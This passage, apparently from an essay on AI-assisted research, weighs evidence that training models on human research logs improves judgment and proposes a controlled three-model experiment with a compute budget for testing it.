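On balance, these studies suggest that cloning improves more than routine work. The models' better choices of data are modest evidence of judgment within a familiar kind of project. The studies offer no comparable evidence that cloning improves the choice of problem or the decision to give up, and Zhong and colleagues' results are slight evidence against it. None of the studies trained a model on human decisions together with the results that led to them, so they reveal little about what a model could learn from a good human log.

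### An experiment that would decide

A better test would start by training three copies of one model on the same amount of text, so that extra training alone couldn't explain a difference between them. The first would train only on research papers. The second would train on papers and the full logs of the projects behind them, including results. The third would train on papers and the altered logs proposed earlier, in which each choice comes from a similar stage of a different project.

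The copies would then advise on new projects in a field that none of the logs covered. Testers would pick decision points at random and ask each copy which experiment to run next. The same coding agent would run every suggestion and then continue the project in the same way for a fixed time. Testers would compare the suggestions by their final results and give no credit for matching what a researcher did.

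| Result in the unfamiliar field | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real logs do no better than papers alone | Logs taught nothing that carries over |
| Real and altered logs both beat papers, by the same amount | Logs taught workflow |
| Real logs beat altered logs | Logs taught some judgment |

Repeating the test in a field that the logs did cover would help identify recipes. If the real logs gave an advantage only in that field, that would suggest the model had learned about the field rather than gained a more general skill.

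The experiment would be large but possible for some kinds of research. Suppose the copies trained on real and altered logs disagree at 30% of decision points, and the copy trained on real logs makes the better suggestion in 60% of those cases. Testers would need about 194 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they would have to present both copies with roughly 650 decisions. They would have to run only the suggestions that differed, two per disagreement, for a total of 388 continuations. At 40 GPU hours each, the budget for a TasteVal task, that comes to about 15,500 GPU hours. Including the copy trained only on papers would take more compute.

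Testing decisions one at a time could undervalue a good diagnostic experiment, because the experiment's benefit depends on whether the agent that continues the project understands the result. Each copy should therefore also direct some projects from start to finish, which would show whether its errors compound. This would still mostly test how well the copies choose experiments rather than problems.
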